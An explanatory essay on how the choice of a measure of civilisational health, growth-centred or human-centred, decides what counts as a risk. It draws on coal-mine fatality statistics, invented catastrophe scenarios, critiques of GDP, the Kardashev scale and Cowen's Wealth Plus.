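# Defining civilisational health for risk management

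## What civilisational health means

Civilisational health is how well a civilisation is doing, and how able it is to keep doing well, by a stated standard. It matters to risk management because every risk is a risk to something. A bank that manages credit risk protects its capital, and a hospital that manages infection risk protects its patients. People who worry about risks to a whole civilisation seldom write down what they are protecting, and they may disagree when they try.

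This framing of the question comes from Risk-First, a book and website on risk in software development. Its author, Rob Moffat, spent years building risk and finance systems in banks (*If Development is a Game, How Do I Win?*, 2022). Risk-First's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Framework* applies the same approach to society and lists seven risks from AI. One is rivalry between AI systems and human institutions. Risk-First's *Synthetic Intelligence Rivalry* describes how firms with few or no human staff might come to trade mainly with one another while the human economy shrinks in importance. Anyone who calls this a risk has to say what it would damage, since total output might well rise. Moffat answers that risks damage health, so to manage them we must first "define health to cover the thing we care about".

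Risk-First offers two possible definitions of civilisational health. In a *human-sustaining* civilisation, health means human interests such as economic stability, job security and social well-being, and the priorities are human prosperity, political stability and ethical governance of AI. In a *post-human* civilisation, health means economic and technological growth, potentially at the expense of human participation, and the priorities are efficiency, optimisation, stability, resource allocation and "anti-fragility" (the capacity to gain from shocks). "Post-human" refers here to how health is measured. People might still be alive in such a civilisation, and even comfortable, but their condition need not count towards its health.

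Neither list can serve as a measure of civilisational health yet. Both include stability, so a stable tyranny would get some credit under either. The human-sustaining list mixes things people want from a civilisation, such as prosperity, with a policy for getting them, AI governance. It also includes job security, which matters largely because most people live on wages. The post-human list has a deeper gap because it includes efficiency, a ratio of output to input, without defining the output.

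### The basic terms

Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, defines a civilisation as a cohesive, long-lasting social structure that coordinates people across time and space and changes its surroundings in an organised way. The definition fits both Byzantium and humanity as a whole, although Sandberg grants that it is debatable whether humanity coordinates enough today to qualify. Civilisation in this global sense is the main subject here.

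A *measure*, or metric, is a rule that assigns one or more scores to a state of the world. An *indicator* is an observable quantity used as evidence of something harder to observe. Infant mortality, for example, is an indicator of the combined quality of nutrition, sanitation and medical care. An *index* combines several indicators into one number using fixed weights or a formula. A *dashboard* shows them side by side and leaves the weighing to the reader, so a rise in one cannot hide a fall in another. A *growth-centred* measure scores a civilisation by its output, energy use or technological capability. Its usual starting point is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the finished goods and services that a country produces in a given period. A *human-centred* measure scores a civilisation by how human beings live and what they can do and decide.

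A *global catastrophic risk* is a risk of very severe worldwide harm from which recovery may be possible. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's long-term prospects. Bales (2025) cites two examples other than extinction from the philosopher Toby Ord: a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship. What counts as a drastic loss depends on the values of the person judging it. *Democratising Risk*, a critical essay on this field of research, raises this as an objection to the field as a whole.

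### Condition, capacity and direction

Risk-First's *Health* considers several meanings of "health" for people, firms, software and states. Survival is the simplest, but it is all or nothing, so it doesn't capture the worse health of somebody who lives through a bad accident. Fitness allows degrees because it compares a thing with others of its kind, such as an old battery's charge with a new one's. Critical acclaim suits films and dinner parties, which people judge when they are over, but it transfers badly to a civilisation, which only a later civilisation could judge in this way. Another meaning is control of the necessary resources. *Health* also includes exposure to risk, or "how precarious the position might be", because a person with an undetected heart condition can feel well until the day it kills them.

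For a civilisation, it helps to sort these meanings into *present condition* and *capacity to withstand shocks*, and to add *direction of travel*, which Moffat's list leaves out. Let H(t) be a society's score on some measure at time t. Present condition is the current value of H. Direction is whether H is rising or falling, and how fast. Capacity is how far H would fall if a particular shock struck, and how long it would take to recover.

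Two invented countries illustrate how current living standards can differ from both recent progress and the ability to withstand a shock. The first has an average income of $60,000 and a life expectancy of 82, and neither has changed in a decade. It imports most of its food through a single port, holds ten days' stock of food, runs its hospitals nearly full and has borrowed as much as lenders will allow. The second country's civil war ended ten years ago. Its average income is $4,000, and life expectancy has risen from 52 to 61. Most households can grow some food, and the government has refilled the granaries.

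The first country is far healthier in its present condition, but the second is heading in a better direction. Their capacity can be compared only for a specified shock. Two months without the port would probably hurt the first country more, while a long drought would hurt the second more. Wealth also matters to capacity, since the rich country could buy reserves, but it is weak because it has not done so.

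The three can also conflict. If the poor country sold its grain and spent the money on consumption, its present condition would improve and its trend would look better still, until the next failed harvest. Sandberg mentions the opposite case, the old question of whether to leave coal in the ground for later generations. Doing so may make living people worse off.

Capacity is also the hardest of the three to observe. Present condition can be read directly from statistics, and direction from a series of them. Assessing capacity means running a test, studying past shocks, or settling for indirect evidence. Governments already report on present condition and on threats separately. As Risk-First points out, the United Kingdom publishes figures for GDP, employment and education, as well as a National Risk Register, which places threats such as floods and pandemics on a grid of likelihood and impact.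 In the 2020 edition, the impact scale ran from A, for an event that costs under £10 million and kills fewer than eight people, to E, for one that costs over £10 billion and kills more than a thousand. The top band had no upper limit, so it would include both an event that killed two thousand people and one that killed everybody.

A register of this kind describes what may strike a society, but assessing capacity also requires knowing how the society would respond. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* proposes indicators of this for risks from advanced AI, and sorts them under vulnerability, "resilience capital" and transformation potential. Transformation potential is a useful addition to the idea of bouncing back, because a society that can only return to its old arrangements may return to whatever made it vulnerable.

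### How far the medical analogy goes

Medicine seems to offer a useful model for civilisational health because doctors distinguish a patient's present state from the risk factors and from the course of the illness. But doctors start with an agreed normal state and a patient who has interests, and a civilisation may have neither. Writers on global problems readily use medical comparisons. Hames, in *The Path to Timeless Harmony*, wants planetary governance to act as an immune system for the species, with a "civilisational dashboard" to supply its information.

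It is hard to define a normal state for a civilisation. Physicians know that a resting pulse of 130 is alarming because they have taken millions of pulses, but there is only one global civilisation, and the regional ones before it differed widely. Sandberg contrasts Viking settlers, who stayed opportunistically where they had wintered, with Greek cities that planned their colonies and a Chinese empire that expanded mostly through integration and governance. None of these sets the standard for a healthy civilisation. Past conditions don't provide a baseline either, because for most of history a large share of children died before they grew up, and nobody would consider a return to that a recovery.

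A civilisation's own interests are even harder to identify. Sandberg thinks that civilisations are not obviously *moral patients*, meaning beings whose welfare counts for its own sake. They do not seem to have experiences, and he finds it hard to imagine one suffering while its members are fine. He does not entirely rule this out, because the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that a group spread out in space could be conscious. But if Sandberg's main view is right, civilisational health resembles the health of soil more than the health of a patient. A farmer calls soil healthy when crops grow in it, which serves the farmer's purposes but does not benefit the soil.

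This is a harder problem for the post-human model than for the human-sustaining one. Its defender has to say who benefits from growth if people are no longer counted, or else argue that technological achievement is valuable even if no one benefits. The beneficiaries could be AI systems with a welfare of their own, but growth alone does not show that anyone benefits.

Comparing a civilisation to a body is also misleading about how the parts relate to the whole. A surgeon can amputate a gangrenous foot without wronging the foot, but the parts of a civilisation are people. Risk-First gives small-scale examples of this conflict. A heroic effort saves a project but ruins the health of the person who made it, or a firm gains by lobbying at the expense of the state and its citizens. Scholars have objected to organic theories of civilisation partly for this reason. In the early twentieth century,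 Oswald Spengler described civilisations as cultural wholes that are born, mature and decline. His critics replied that he had treated populations full of internal conflict as a single body with a single fate. A society may appear to be adapting when one group is gaining and another is being evicted. The immune-system comparison carries a further danger, because an immune system destroys what it classifies as foreign, and some governments have classified dissidents that way.

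The idea that civilisations follow a fixed life cycle is also weak. Sandberg draws on Karl Popper's argument that ideas change the course of societies, and that nobody can predict an idea before somebody has it. One of Sandberg's examples is the 1944 Bretton Woods conference, where a particular group of people, with some luck, designed a monetary system for much of the world. It is even unclear what counts as the death of a civilisation. Japan's Meiji Restoration transformed the society but arguably continued the same civilisation.

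Sandberg himself looks for a civilisation's virtues, acquired traits that produce good outcomes or are good in themselves. His candidates include prudence about survival, patience (which the writer Stewart Brand called "a core competency of a healthy civilization") and truthfulness, by which he means keeping a civilisation's model of itself accurate. Because such traits are lasting dispositions, they indicate a civilisation's capacity more than its present condition. Identifying them still requires choosing a standard. At least on an Aristotelian view, Sandberg says, a virtue needs a *telos*, an end for the being to strive towards. That end could be the summed well-being of the inhabitants, or it could be the civilisation's own practice of holding itself together, which a tyranny might do very well.

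The physicist Freeman Dyson looked to nature for the standard. In a passage from *Disturbing the Universe* (1979) that Michael McNeil posted to an early online discussion group, Dyson imagines a million species descended from humanity and spread across the galaxy. Some go insane, but the sane ones adapt and survive better. He defines sanity as nothing more than "the ability to live in harmony with nature's laws". This standard may work for a million species, because selection can keep the population sane by removing those that fail. But if our civilisation is alone, as Sandberg assumes, its failure would leave no others to carry on. Any regime that lasted would also count as sane by this test.

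Dyson's other medical image is more instructive. *Greening the Heavens* (Moynihan, 2020) quotes a 1964 letter in which Dyson feared that intelligence might prove "a cancer of purposeless technological exploitation", able to cover a galaxy in a few million years. Because tumours grow too, the image is an objection to measuring a civilisation's health by its growth. Yet Dyson also proposed surrounding stars with collectors to capture their entire output, and in 1972 he imagined a civilisation spreading from comet to comet by planting trees, which he called the greening of the galaxy. All of these are expansion on an enormous scale. The cancer differs in being purposeless, which a growth rate cannot show.

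The analogy is still useful in a more modest form. Jackson (2026), in *Prosperity as Health*, describes how a body under chronic strain keeps adapting, and how each adaptation takes a toll. Physiologists call the accumulated burden *allostatic load*. The body wears down gradually, and disease comes later. Societies can plausibly fail in the same way, with respectable indicators year after year while their reserves run down. Jackson also contrasts health, which he sees as a balance that nobody can stockpile, with an economy governed by the pursuit of rising GDP, in which no level counts as enough. This contrast needs more care. Societies do stockpile grain, savings and knowledge. A country stuck in stable poverty is in a kind of balance, yet the poor country in the example above needs to grow.

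Clinical practice also has habits worth copying. A good doctor does not reduce a patient to one number, and knows that a drug can lower a fever without curing the infection. Doctors also agree on much of what counts as illness without agreeing on what perfect health is. A definition of civilisational health can likewise start from famine, epidemic and war, which count as damage by almost any standard because they usually wreck both output and lives. The choice between a growth-centred and a human-centred measure matters most when output rises while people become worse off.

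## How the choice of measure decides what counts as a risk

A risk is a possible loss, and a loss is a fall in some measure of how well things are going. An event that cannot lower the measure is therefore not a risk under that measure, even if it is bad in other ways. For example, if output rose while people became worse off, a risk manager responsible for protecting people's welfare would raise the alarm, while one responsible for protecting output would report a good year.

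Professional risk managers already accept something close to these premises. *Risk management* (2018), a set of guidelines that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reviewed in 2023 and left in force, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". By this definition, an organisation with no objectives would face no risks, whatever happened to it. ISO wrote the guidelines for any organisation in any sector, so users have to supply their own objectives. A chemical firm and the town downwind of it could both follow the guidelines faithfully and, because their objectives differ, produce risk registers with almost no entries in common.

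ERA's *Risk*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, also gives ISO's notes to the definition, which define an effect as a deviation from the expected that can be positive, negative or both. A risk register that uses output as its measure would therefore list a possible doubling of output as an opportunity. The word "expected" also helps to set the baseline for a loss. Suppose everyone expects an economy to grow by 2% and it doesn't grow at all. Output hasn't fallen since last year, but the country is poorer than it would have been with that growth, and it makes sense to call the difference a loss.

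The choice of baseline can be enough to make something count as a risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has classed ageing as a global catastrophic risk, which Sundaram and Mani (2025) call perhaps controversial in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*. Ageing kills an enormous number of people every year, but that number is about what people expect, so ageing looks like a catastrophe only when compared with a world in which medicine has abolished it.

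A ministry that measures only output might still list falling wages as a risk, because angry workers strike and riot, and riots close factories. It would list them only as a cause of lost output, and would remove them if it found that policing was a cheaper way to keep the factories open. The list of risks therefore depends on the manager's beliefs about causes and on how many years ahead the manager traces the consequences, as well as on the measure.

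Dangers are real, but what counts as a risk depends on the measure used. Even someone who thinks the probability of a flood is as objective as the height of a mountain has to say what the flood would damage, because the same water can ruin a street of houses and restore a marsh. *Science, Values, and Risk* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1997) goes further. It rejects the usual conception of risk as "the chance of injury, damage, or loss", which experts can supposedly quantify objectively, and argues that although dangers are real, there is no such thing as "objective risk". Risk can depend on a measure without that stronger claim being true.

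### Deaths per ton and deaths per miner

People who agree that death is the loss to avoid can still disagree about whether an industry has become safer. Kunreuther and Slovic take an example from the risk analysts Richard Wilson and Edmund Crouch. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths in coal mines fell greatly per ton of coal but rose slightly per employee.

American coal mining figures allow a check. *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*, from the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration, gives the number of deaths and the number of miners. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Coal Production, Selected Years, 1949-2011* shows that output rose from 560.4 million short tons in 1950 to 612.7 million in 1970. The same agency's *Coal Mining Productivity, Selected Years, 1949-2011* shows that output per hour of work rose from 0.76 tons to 2.30 tons over the same period. The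 rates below are calculated from these figures.

| | 1950 | 1970 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miners | 483,239 | 144,480 | −70% |
| Deaths | 643 | 260 | −60% |
| Deaths per million short tons | 1.15 | 0.42 | −63% |
| Deaths per thousand miners | 1.33 | 1.80 | +35% |
| Deaths per million hours worked | 0.87 | 0.98 | +12% |

Deaths per hour equal deaths per ton multiplied by tons per hour. Because productivity tripled, deaths per ton could fall by almost two thirds even if an hour's work became no safer. Some of the extra productivity came from a shift to surface mining, which supplied a quarter of the coal in 1950 and 44% in 1970.

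The 35% rise in deaths per miner is less reliable than it looks, because deaths vary widely from year to year. There were 260 deaths in 1970, compared with 203 in 1969 and 181 in 1971. The MSHA figures give an average of 1.54 deaths a year per thousand miners over the five years centred on 1950, and 1.55 over the five years centred on 1970. This suggests that a miner's chance of dying at work hardly changed in twenty years. Deaths per miner still show no progress, while the other measure shows great progress.

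Crouch and Wilson thought that each measure suited a different user. Fischhoff quotes them in *Risk*, a guide to risk controversies for a committee of the US National Research Council. In their view, a nation that needs a certain amount of coal should look at deaths per million tons, while a labour leader may care more about deaths per thousand employees. This is reasonable, within limits. Fewer miners did die in 1970, which was a real gain for the nation, but union members faced the same odds of being killed at work as their fathers had.

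The dispute is much older than this example. In the labour magazine article *Reuben Williams and His Brothers*, Silverman (1927) accused statisticians of counting deaths per ton of coal to "cover up the wholesale slaughter in American mines". Silverman also reported that an American bituminous miner produced three times as much coal in a day as an English or German one. At that rate, three times as many men could die per day worked in an American mine, and its deaths per ton would still be the same. Silverman cited the statistician Royal Meeker, who held that the only accurate basis was the number of hours workers had been exposed to the hazard.

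The measure also affects what counts as a remedy. Replacing half the miners with machines is a safety improvement when measured by deaths per ton, even if the remaining miners are in as much danger as before. Deaths per hour fall only if the work becomes safer. Fischhoff makes a similar point about where an analyst starts the story of an accident. If the story of a car crash starts with the loss of control, the remedies include median barriers and seat belts. If it starts with a household's need to go shopping, they also include public transport.

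Analysts have used many other units. Fischhoff's examples include deaths per hour of exposure, lost working days and lost life expectancy, which gives extra weight to the deaths of the young. He points out that a definition limited to one kind of harm favours technologies that do their harm in several ways. If only deaths are counted, a plant that causes a few deaths, some chronic illness and some damage to wildlife will look better than one that does all its harm by killing. He adds that definitions are often limited inadvertently, by convention or by an agency's jurisdiction. For a civilisation, the equivalent mistake would be to count only deaths, and so to judge a society healthy when its members had survived but lost their income and their say in public life.

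### Expected loss and floors

A manager who has settled on a measure still needs a rule for combining the size of a loss with its likelihood. Let H₀ be the score a civilisation would have without event *i*, Hᵢ its score if the event happens, and pᵢ the probability of the event in a given year. The commonest rule multiplies the two:

Expected loss from event *i* = pᵢ × (H₀ − Hᵢ)

The alternative is to choose a floor, F, a minimum level that no gain elsewhere may buy off, and to ask how likely the civilisation is to end up beneath it:

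Risk of breaching the floor = probability that H < F

Expected loss uses all the information about size, but it treats a steady toll and a rare disaster alike. An industry that kills 100 people every year has the same expected deaths per year as one with a 1% yearly chance of killing 10,000. Fischhoff recommends adding a measure of spread or uncertainty where averages are inadequate. The US National Academies note a related complaint, that a single figure doesn't satisfy people who want to consider different kinds of injury or death separately.

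A floor set between the two death tolls separates those two industries. But it gives no weight to losses that don't reach it, and no extra weight to losses that go far beyond it. The two rules therefore disagree when a frequent, moderate loss stays above the floor and a rare one breaches it. They also disagree when two events both breach the floor and the likelier one does much less damage.

### Four invented events

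In this invented example, a world of 8 billion people faces four possible events. The events stay fixed and only the measure changes. The probabilities are not forecasts.

| Event | Yearly probability | Output | Median income | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis | 5% | −6% | −6% | none |
| Pandemic | 1% | −3% | −3% | 80 million |
| Automation | 2% | +100% | −30% | none |
| Extinction | 0.1% | −100% | −100% | 8 billion |

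Median income is the level that half the population is above and half is below. If output doubles while the median falls by 30%, most of the new income has gone to people above the median or to entities that don't count as people. Multiplying each effect by its probability gives the expected change per year.

| Event | Expected output | Expected median income | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
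| Financial crisis | −0.3% | −0.3% | 0 |
| Pandemic | −0.03% | −0.03% | 0.8 million |
| Automation | +2% | −0.6% | 0 |
| Extinction | −0.1% | −0.1% | 8 million |

Measured by output, the financial crisis is the worst of the four events, three times as bad as extinction. Measured by median income, automation is the worst. Measured by deaths, extinction is the worst and the pandemic is second, while the other two events don't count as risks.

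Some of these rankings depend on the invented probabilities. If automation had a yearly probability below 1%, the financial crisis would rank above it on median income. But automation would not be a risk to output at any probability, because it increases output. Better forecasting can change an event's rank, but whether the event counts as a risk at all depends on the measure.

The measure also determines which trade-offs a manager will accept. Suppose a research programme would raise the yearly chance of automation from 2% to 3%, and the yearly chance of extinction from 0.1% to 0.2%. Expected output would rise by 0.9%, so a manager who looks only at output should approve the programme, even though expected deaths would rise by 8 million a year.

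A financial crisis outranks extinction when the measure counts only one year's output. Suppose that output stays 6% down for five years after a crisis and then recovers completely. The total loss is 30% of one year's output, or 1.5% once multiplied by the crisis's probability. Extinction means losing a full year's output every year from then on. If output would otherwise have stayed level, extinction becomes the larger expected loss when the manager looks more than 15 years ahead. The time horizon is therefore part of the measure, although it seldom appears in the measure's name.

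The entry for median income under extinction also depends on a choice, because the median is undefined when nobody is left. Recording it as a fall of 100% is sensible, but an analyst who averaged only over years with income data would mistakenly leave extinction out.

A floor gives different results again, depending on its level. If the floor is half of present output, only extinction breaches it. If it is 95%, both the crisis and extinction breach it, and the crisis is fifty times as great a risk because it is fifty times as likely. People who recommend floors as a guard against catastrophe need to set them low enough that output stays above them in ordinary bad years. Automation does not breach a floor under output at any level, so the manager needs a floor under median income to count it as a risk. A floor at 80% of present median income would make automation the greatest risk, at 2% a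 year.

### What official definitions count

Governments and researchers have listed large-scale risks without first agreeing on a measure. For example, the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 covers risks that could bring down critical infrastructure or cause "significant harm to human civilization". It names natural disasters such as supervolcanoes and asteroid strikes, along with nuclear war, severe pandemics, abrupt climate change and threats from emerging technologies. Sundaram and Mani, who quote the Act in their review for the United Nations disaster-reduction office, find the criteria for choosing these risks unclear.

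A plausible explanation is that the drafters did not need any criteria. A nuclear war or a supervolcano would lower output, incomes and population together, so people with different standards can agree to list it. The automation event in the invented example could not be listed on that basis, because it destroys no infrastructure, and whether it harms civilisation depends on whether the measure is growth-centred or human-centred. It might qualify as a threat from an emerging technology, but only after somebody had decided that it was a threat.

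The United Kingdom's National Risk Register is more explicit. Its 2020 scales for cost and deaths each have an open-ended top band, which works much like a floor. If the invented events struck Britain in proportion to its size, the financial crisis would reach the top band for cost, and the pandemic and extinction would reach it on both scales. Only likelihood would then distinguish the three, and the crisis would rank first as the most likely. Automation would register on neither scale because it kills nobody and raises national output.

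Researchers who study global catastrophes often set a threshold by population loss instead. Sundaram and Mani cite work that sets it at a loss of at least 10% of the world's people, and up to 25%. A pandemic that killed 80 million out of 8 billion people would kill 1%, far below that threshold. It might still qualify under their wording if it drastically changed the course of human society, but then somebody would have to define a drastic change and choose a standard for judging whether it was for the better or the worse.

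Definitions of existential risk differ in whose survival they count. Bostrom's 2002 definition, quoted by Sundaram and Mani, refers to the annihilation of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Intelligent machines built on Earth would seem to qualify as such life, so a future in which they flourished and humans died out might not count as a catastrophe. However, Bostrom's next lines describe humankind as being in peril, which suggests that human extinction would count. Toby Ord's later definition refers to humanity's long-term potential, so it is harder to read as including machines. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asks whether an event could kill everyone, or kill so many that the survivors could not rebuild current standards of living. An event that left people comfortable but with no say in their future would not meet that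 test, because it need not kill anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts the same outcome as an existential catastrophe if the loss of influence is permanent, even if material prosperity continues.

### Whether judgement can fill the gaps

A fair objection is that nobody manages risk by formula alone. A finance minister who ignored a 30% fall in the typical household's income because output had doubled would soon lose office. Kunreuther and Slovic argue that judgement enters technical assessments at every stage, from setting up the problem to choosing which harms to include. The National Academies give an example from the 1970s, when comparisons of coal with nuclear power left out the possibility of slowing the growth in energy demand.

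Managers can care about things their official measure leaves out. For example, a government may publish GDP every quarter while its ministers also worry about household income. But a minister who adds household income to the list of risks is applying a second measure that nobody has written down, so the list still depends on a standard. The next minister may not share that unwritten standard, and outsiders will find it hard to check.

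Unaided judgement can also go badly wrong about rare disasters. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) examined the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York State. Some people worried that the collider might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists used the survival of the Moon and the stars, which cosmic rays strike constantly, to set upper limits on the probability. One group described its limit of 2 in 100 million, over the ten years of the experiment, as "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied this limit by the world's population, then about 6 billion, and found that it allowed for up to 120 expected deaths. Another group wrote that limits of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". By the same calculation, those limits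 allow for up to 600,000 and 120,000 expected deaths.

Kent stresses that these were upper limits, not estimates. Physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against killer strangelets convincing, so the true risk was probably far smaller. He objected to what the experts had been willing to call safe. He calculated that the chance of catastrophe would have to be no higher than about 1 in a million billion per year to be consistent with existing radiation policy, even with no value placed on future generations. The group that had written of a comfortable margin withdrew the remark after he criticised it. Kent also recounts a published interview in which the physicist Compton reportedly treated a three-in-a-million chance of global catastrophe as roughly the most he would accept in the first atomic bomb tests. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suspected that Compton had made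 up the number on the spot.

Judgement also depends on wording. Kunreuther and Slovic describe an experiment in which people imagined having lung cancer and choosing between surgery and radiation. Some read the chances of surviving and others the equivalent chances of dying. The share who chose radiation was 18% with one wording and 44% with the other, and the effect was as strong among physicians as among laypeople. A manager who reads "output doubled" may react differently to the same event than one who reads "the median household lost 30% of its income".

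Laypeople sometimes notice losses that experts' measures omit. Experts tend to equate riskiness with expected deaths per year, according to Kunreuther and Slovic, whereas the public also considers whether a risk is fair, whether people can control it and how it might affect future generations. Fischhoff adds that worry is itself a harm. People who live near a hazardous plant may be anxious about it for years, which can affect their health and marriages even if the plant never has an accident.

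So a persistent gap between judgement and a measure is worth investigating, but either could be wrong. In the collider case, a written measure, expected deaths, exposed a poor judgement. In the automation example, someone would have to use judgement to correct the measure, and argue against a statistic that showed output had doubled.

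## Measuring health by growth

Statisticians usually calculate GDP by adding up spending:

GDP = C + I + G + (X − M)

C is household consumption, I is investment in things like buildings and machinery, and G is government spending on goods and services. X is exports and M is imports, which statisticians subtract because the other terms include goods from abroad. Economic growth is the rise in GDP from one year to the next, after adjusting for inflation.

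### What GDP leaves out, and how it became a goal

GDP mostly counts things that people buy and sell. A restaurant meal adds its full price, while the same meal cooked at home adds only the cost of the ingredients. Occhipinti, Eyre and Hynes (2023), in *Towards a Well-Being Economy*, cite an estimate that Americans' unpaid work, such as caring and volunteering, was worth $2.293 trillion in 2021, or 9.8% of that year's GDP. They think the true figure is higher.

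GDP also includes spending that only repairs damage, which economists call *defensive expenditure*. Hensher, McCartney and Ochodo (2024), in *Health Economics in a World of Uneconomic Growth*, point out that when air pollution makes people ill, their medicines and hospital stays add to GDP, as does rebuilding a town after a bushfire. Because GDP is a gross measure, it does not subtract the loss of value when machines wear out or a mine is exhausted. If a country felled its last forest, its GDP would include the timber without any deduction for the lost forest.

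It can even be unclear which country produced some output. In 2016 Ireland's statisticians reported that the economy had grown by 26% the year before, largely because multinational firms had moved patents and other assets there. Irish households' living standards had not risen by anything close to 26%.

The people who built these accounts knew about many of the gaps. The economist Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates of American national income in the 1930s, warned that a nation's welfare "can scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, quotes him to argue for a wider set of indicators. But governments had urgent uses for a measure of production. During the Second World War, Britain and the United States used national accounts to work out how much they could spend on arms without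 causing shortages elsewhere. After the war, growth itself became an aim. Occhipinti and colleagues date the change to 1960, when members of the new Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) pledged to pursue the highest sustainable growth. A year later, its ministers set a joint target of 50% growth over the decade.

van Hoften, Pouw and Rammelt (2026), in *Bridging beyond GDP and degrowth*, describe the reasoning behind this. Growth would trickle down to the poor, and it would pay for social and environmental programmes. On this view output is an indicator of how well people are doing, or a means to it. Other growth-centred measures drop even that link with people.

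### The Kardashev scale

The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed his scale in 1964 while estimating how much power an extraterrestrial civilisation could put into a radio transmitter. In the usual modern reading, a Type I civilisation commands the energy resources of its planet, Type II those of its star and Type III those of its galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan later spaced the types evenly, ten orders of magnitude apart, and allowed fractions between them. With P as power in watts, his version gives:

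K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts world energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules (6 × 10²⁰ joules). *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) uses 600.3 exajoules. Dividing by the 31.5 million seconds in a year gives an average of 1.9 × 10¹³ watts. The base-10 logarithm is 13.28, so K = 0.73.

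Because the Kardashev scale is logarithmic, large increases in energy use raise the score only slightly. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) gives world energy use in about 1800 as 6,000 terawatt-hours a year, which works out at K = 0.58. Energy use has since risen roughly 28-fold, but humanity's score has risen by only 0.15. Reaching Type I would require another 525-fold increase, which would take about 316 years at 2% annual growth. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) extends the trend since 1975 and puts the date at around 2500.

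The scale is flawed as a measure of health because it counts every watt, whatever it is used for. The Energy Institute's review also reports that two thirds of the world's energy supply is wasted as heat, and that an electric car needs less than a third of the energy of a petrol one. If every driver switched to an electric car and drove as before, humanity's score would fall.

Gurses tries to correct for efficiency by adding a second index, B, for the energy a civilisation uses to set one bit of matter to a chosen value. The energy per logic operation in computers has fallen by 11.7 orders of magnitude since 1950, which raises B by 1.17. World energy demand rose about six-fold over roughly the same period, which raises K, the original scale, by only 0.08. Almost all the growth in computing capability therefore came from efficiency, which K does not measure. The corrected index still does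 not account for what people compute.

Using enough energy to score highly can even be harmful, because nearly all of it ends up as heat. If a Type I civilisation drew its 10¹⁶ watts from nuclear fusion on Earth, it would release about 20 watts of heat per square metre of the planet's surface, around five times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Using sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway would add much less heat.

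It would be unfair to blame Kardashev for this. Ćirković (2016), in *Kardashev's Classification at 50+*, stresses that the scale was a practical guide for astronomers, who can only find civilisations that are visible from a great distance. He discusses Galántai's proposal to rank civilisations by how well they could withstand catastrophes, from those that a local disaster could destroy to those immune to every threat. This ranking is much closer to a measure of civilisational health. Ćirković objects that nobody could detect such robustness from afar, which is a serious drawback when searching with telescopes but irrelevant to people managing risks to their own civilisation. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) also criticises the scale for considering only power, but finds no obvious replacement.

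The scale can badly misjudge health, as one of Ćirković's own examples shows. In the film *Forbidden Planet*, a race called the Krell has left behind an underground machine with almost unlimited power. Ćirković places the machine's energy resources safely above Type I, and perhaps near Type II, although its builders have been extinct for 200,000 years.

### Social development and Wealth Plus

In *The Measure of Civilization*, the historian Ian Morris (2013) compares East and West since the last ice age by scoring societies on energy capture, social organisation, war-making capacity and information technology. Energy capture includes food and raw materials as well as fuel, and he uses the size of the largest city as his indicator of organisation. Each component is worth up to 250 points, with 250 set at the highest level any society had reached in 2000. In that year the West scored 906 and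 the East 565.

Morris measured how much a society can get done. He did not claim that a higher score makes people happier or a society more admirable. For the year 2000, he gave the West all 250 points for war-making capacity and the East 12.5. An eastern arms build-up that closed this gap would have raised the East's total score by 42% even if nobody there lived any better. Military power may help a society survive, but a nuclear arsenal is also one of the things most likely to destroy it, and the index counts only the capability. The economic historian Eric Jones noted in a review of the book that energy capture has the most influence on the combined score, so in practice the index has a good deal in common with Kardashev's scale.

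In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), the economist Tyler Cowen starts from GDP and broadens it into Wealth Plus, the total value a society produces, including leisure, household production and environmental amenities. He argues that societies should maximise the sustainable growth rate of Wealth Plus over the long run, so a boom that ended in collapse would not meet his standard.

Cowen also holds that people have nearly absolute rights, which a society may not violate to grow faster. On this view, a government may not enslave a minority even if doing so would raise growth.

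How much this protects people depends on which rights are included, and Cowen doesn't provide a complete list. In the invented automation event from the previous section, output doubled and median income fell by 30%, but nobody was robbed or assaulted. Wealth Plus would probably record a large gain, and might even count the new leisure of people who had lost their jobs as a benefit. A right to a minimum income would change the verdict, but that constraint would then serve the purpose that a human-centred measure serves elsewhere. Cowen's best answer is that faster growth eventually helps the poor too, which is an empirical claim.

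### Testing the case for growth

Cowen and other defenders of growth rely on several claims, which can be set out as an argument:

Premise 1: Growth compounds, so small differences in its rate become large differences in living standards.

Premise 2: Growth has gone together with longer and better lives.

Premise 3: Statisticians can measure growth regularly and in the same way everywhere.

Premise 4: Growth pays for protection against disaster.

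Conclusion: A civilisation should judge its health mainly by its growth.

The arithmetic behind premise 1 is beyond dispute. An economy that grows 1% a year is 2.7 times its original size after a century. At 2% it is 7.2 times, and at 3% it is 19 times. Cowen calculates that if the American economy had grown one percentage point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans. Recent history also supports the premise. According to the Energy Institute's review, the world economy has grown 14-fold in 75 years, or about 3.6% a year. Population more than tripled over that time, so output per person grew roughly 1.9% a year.

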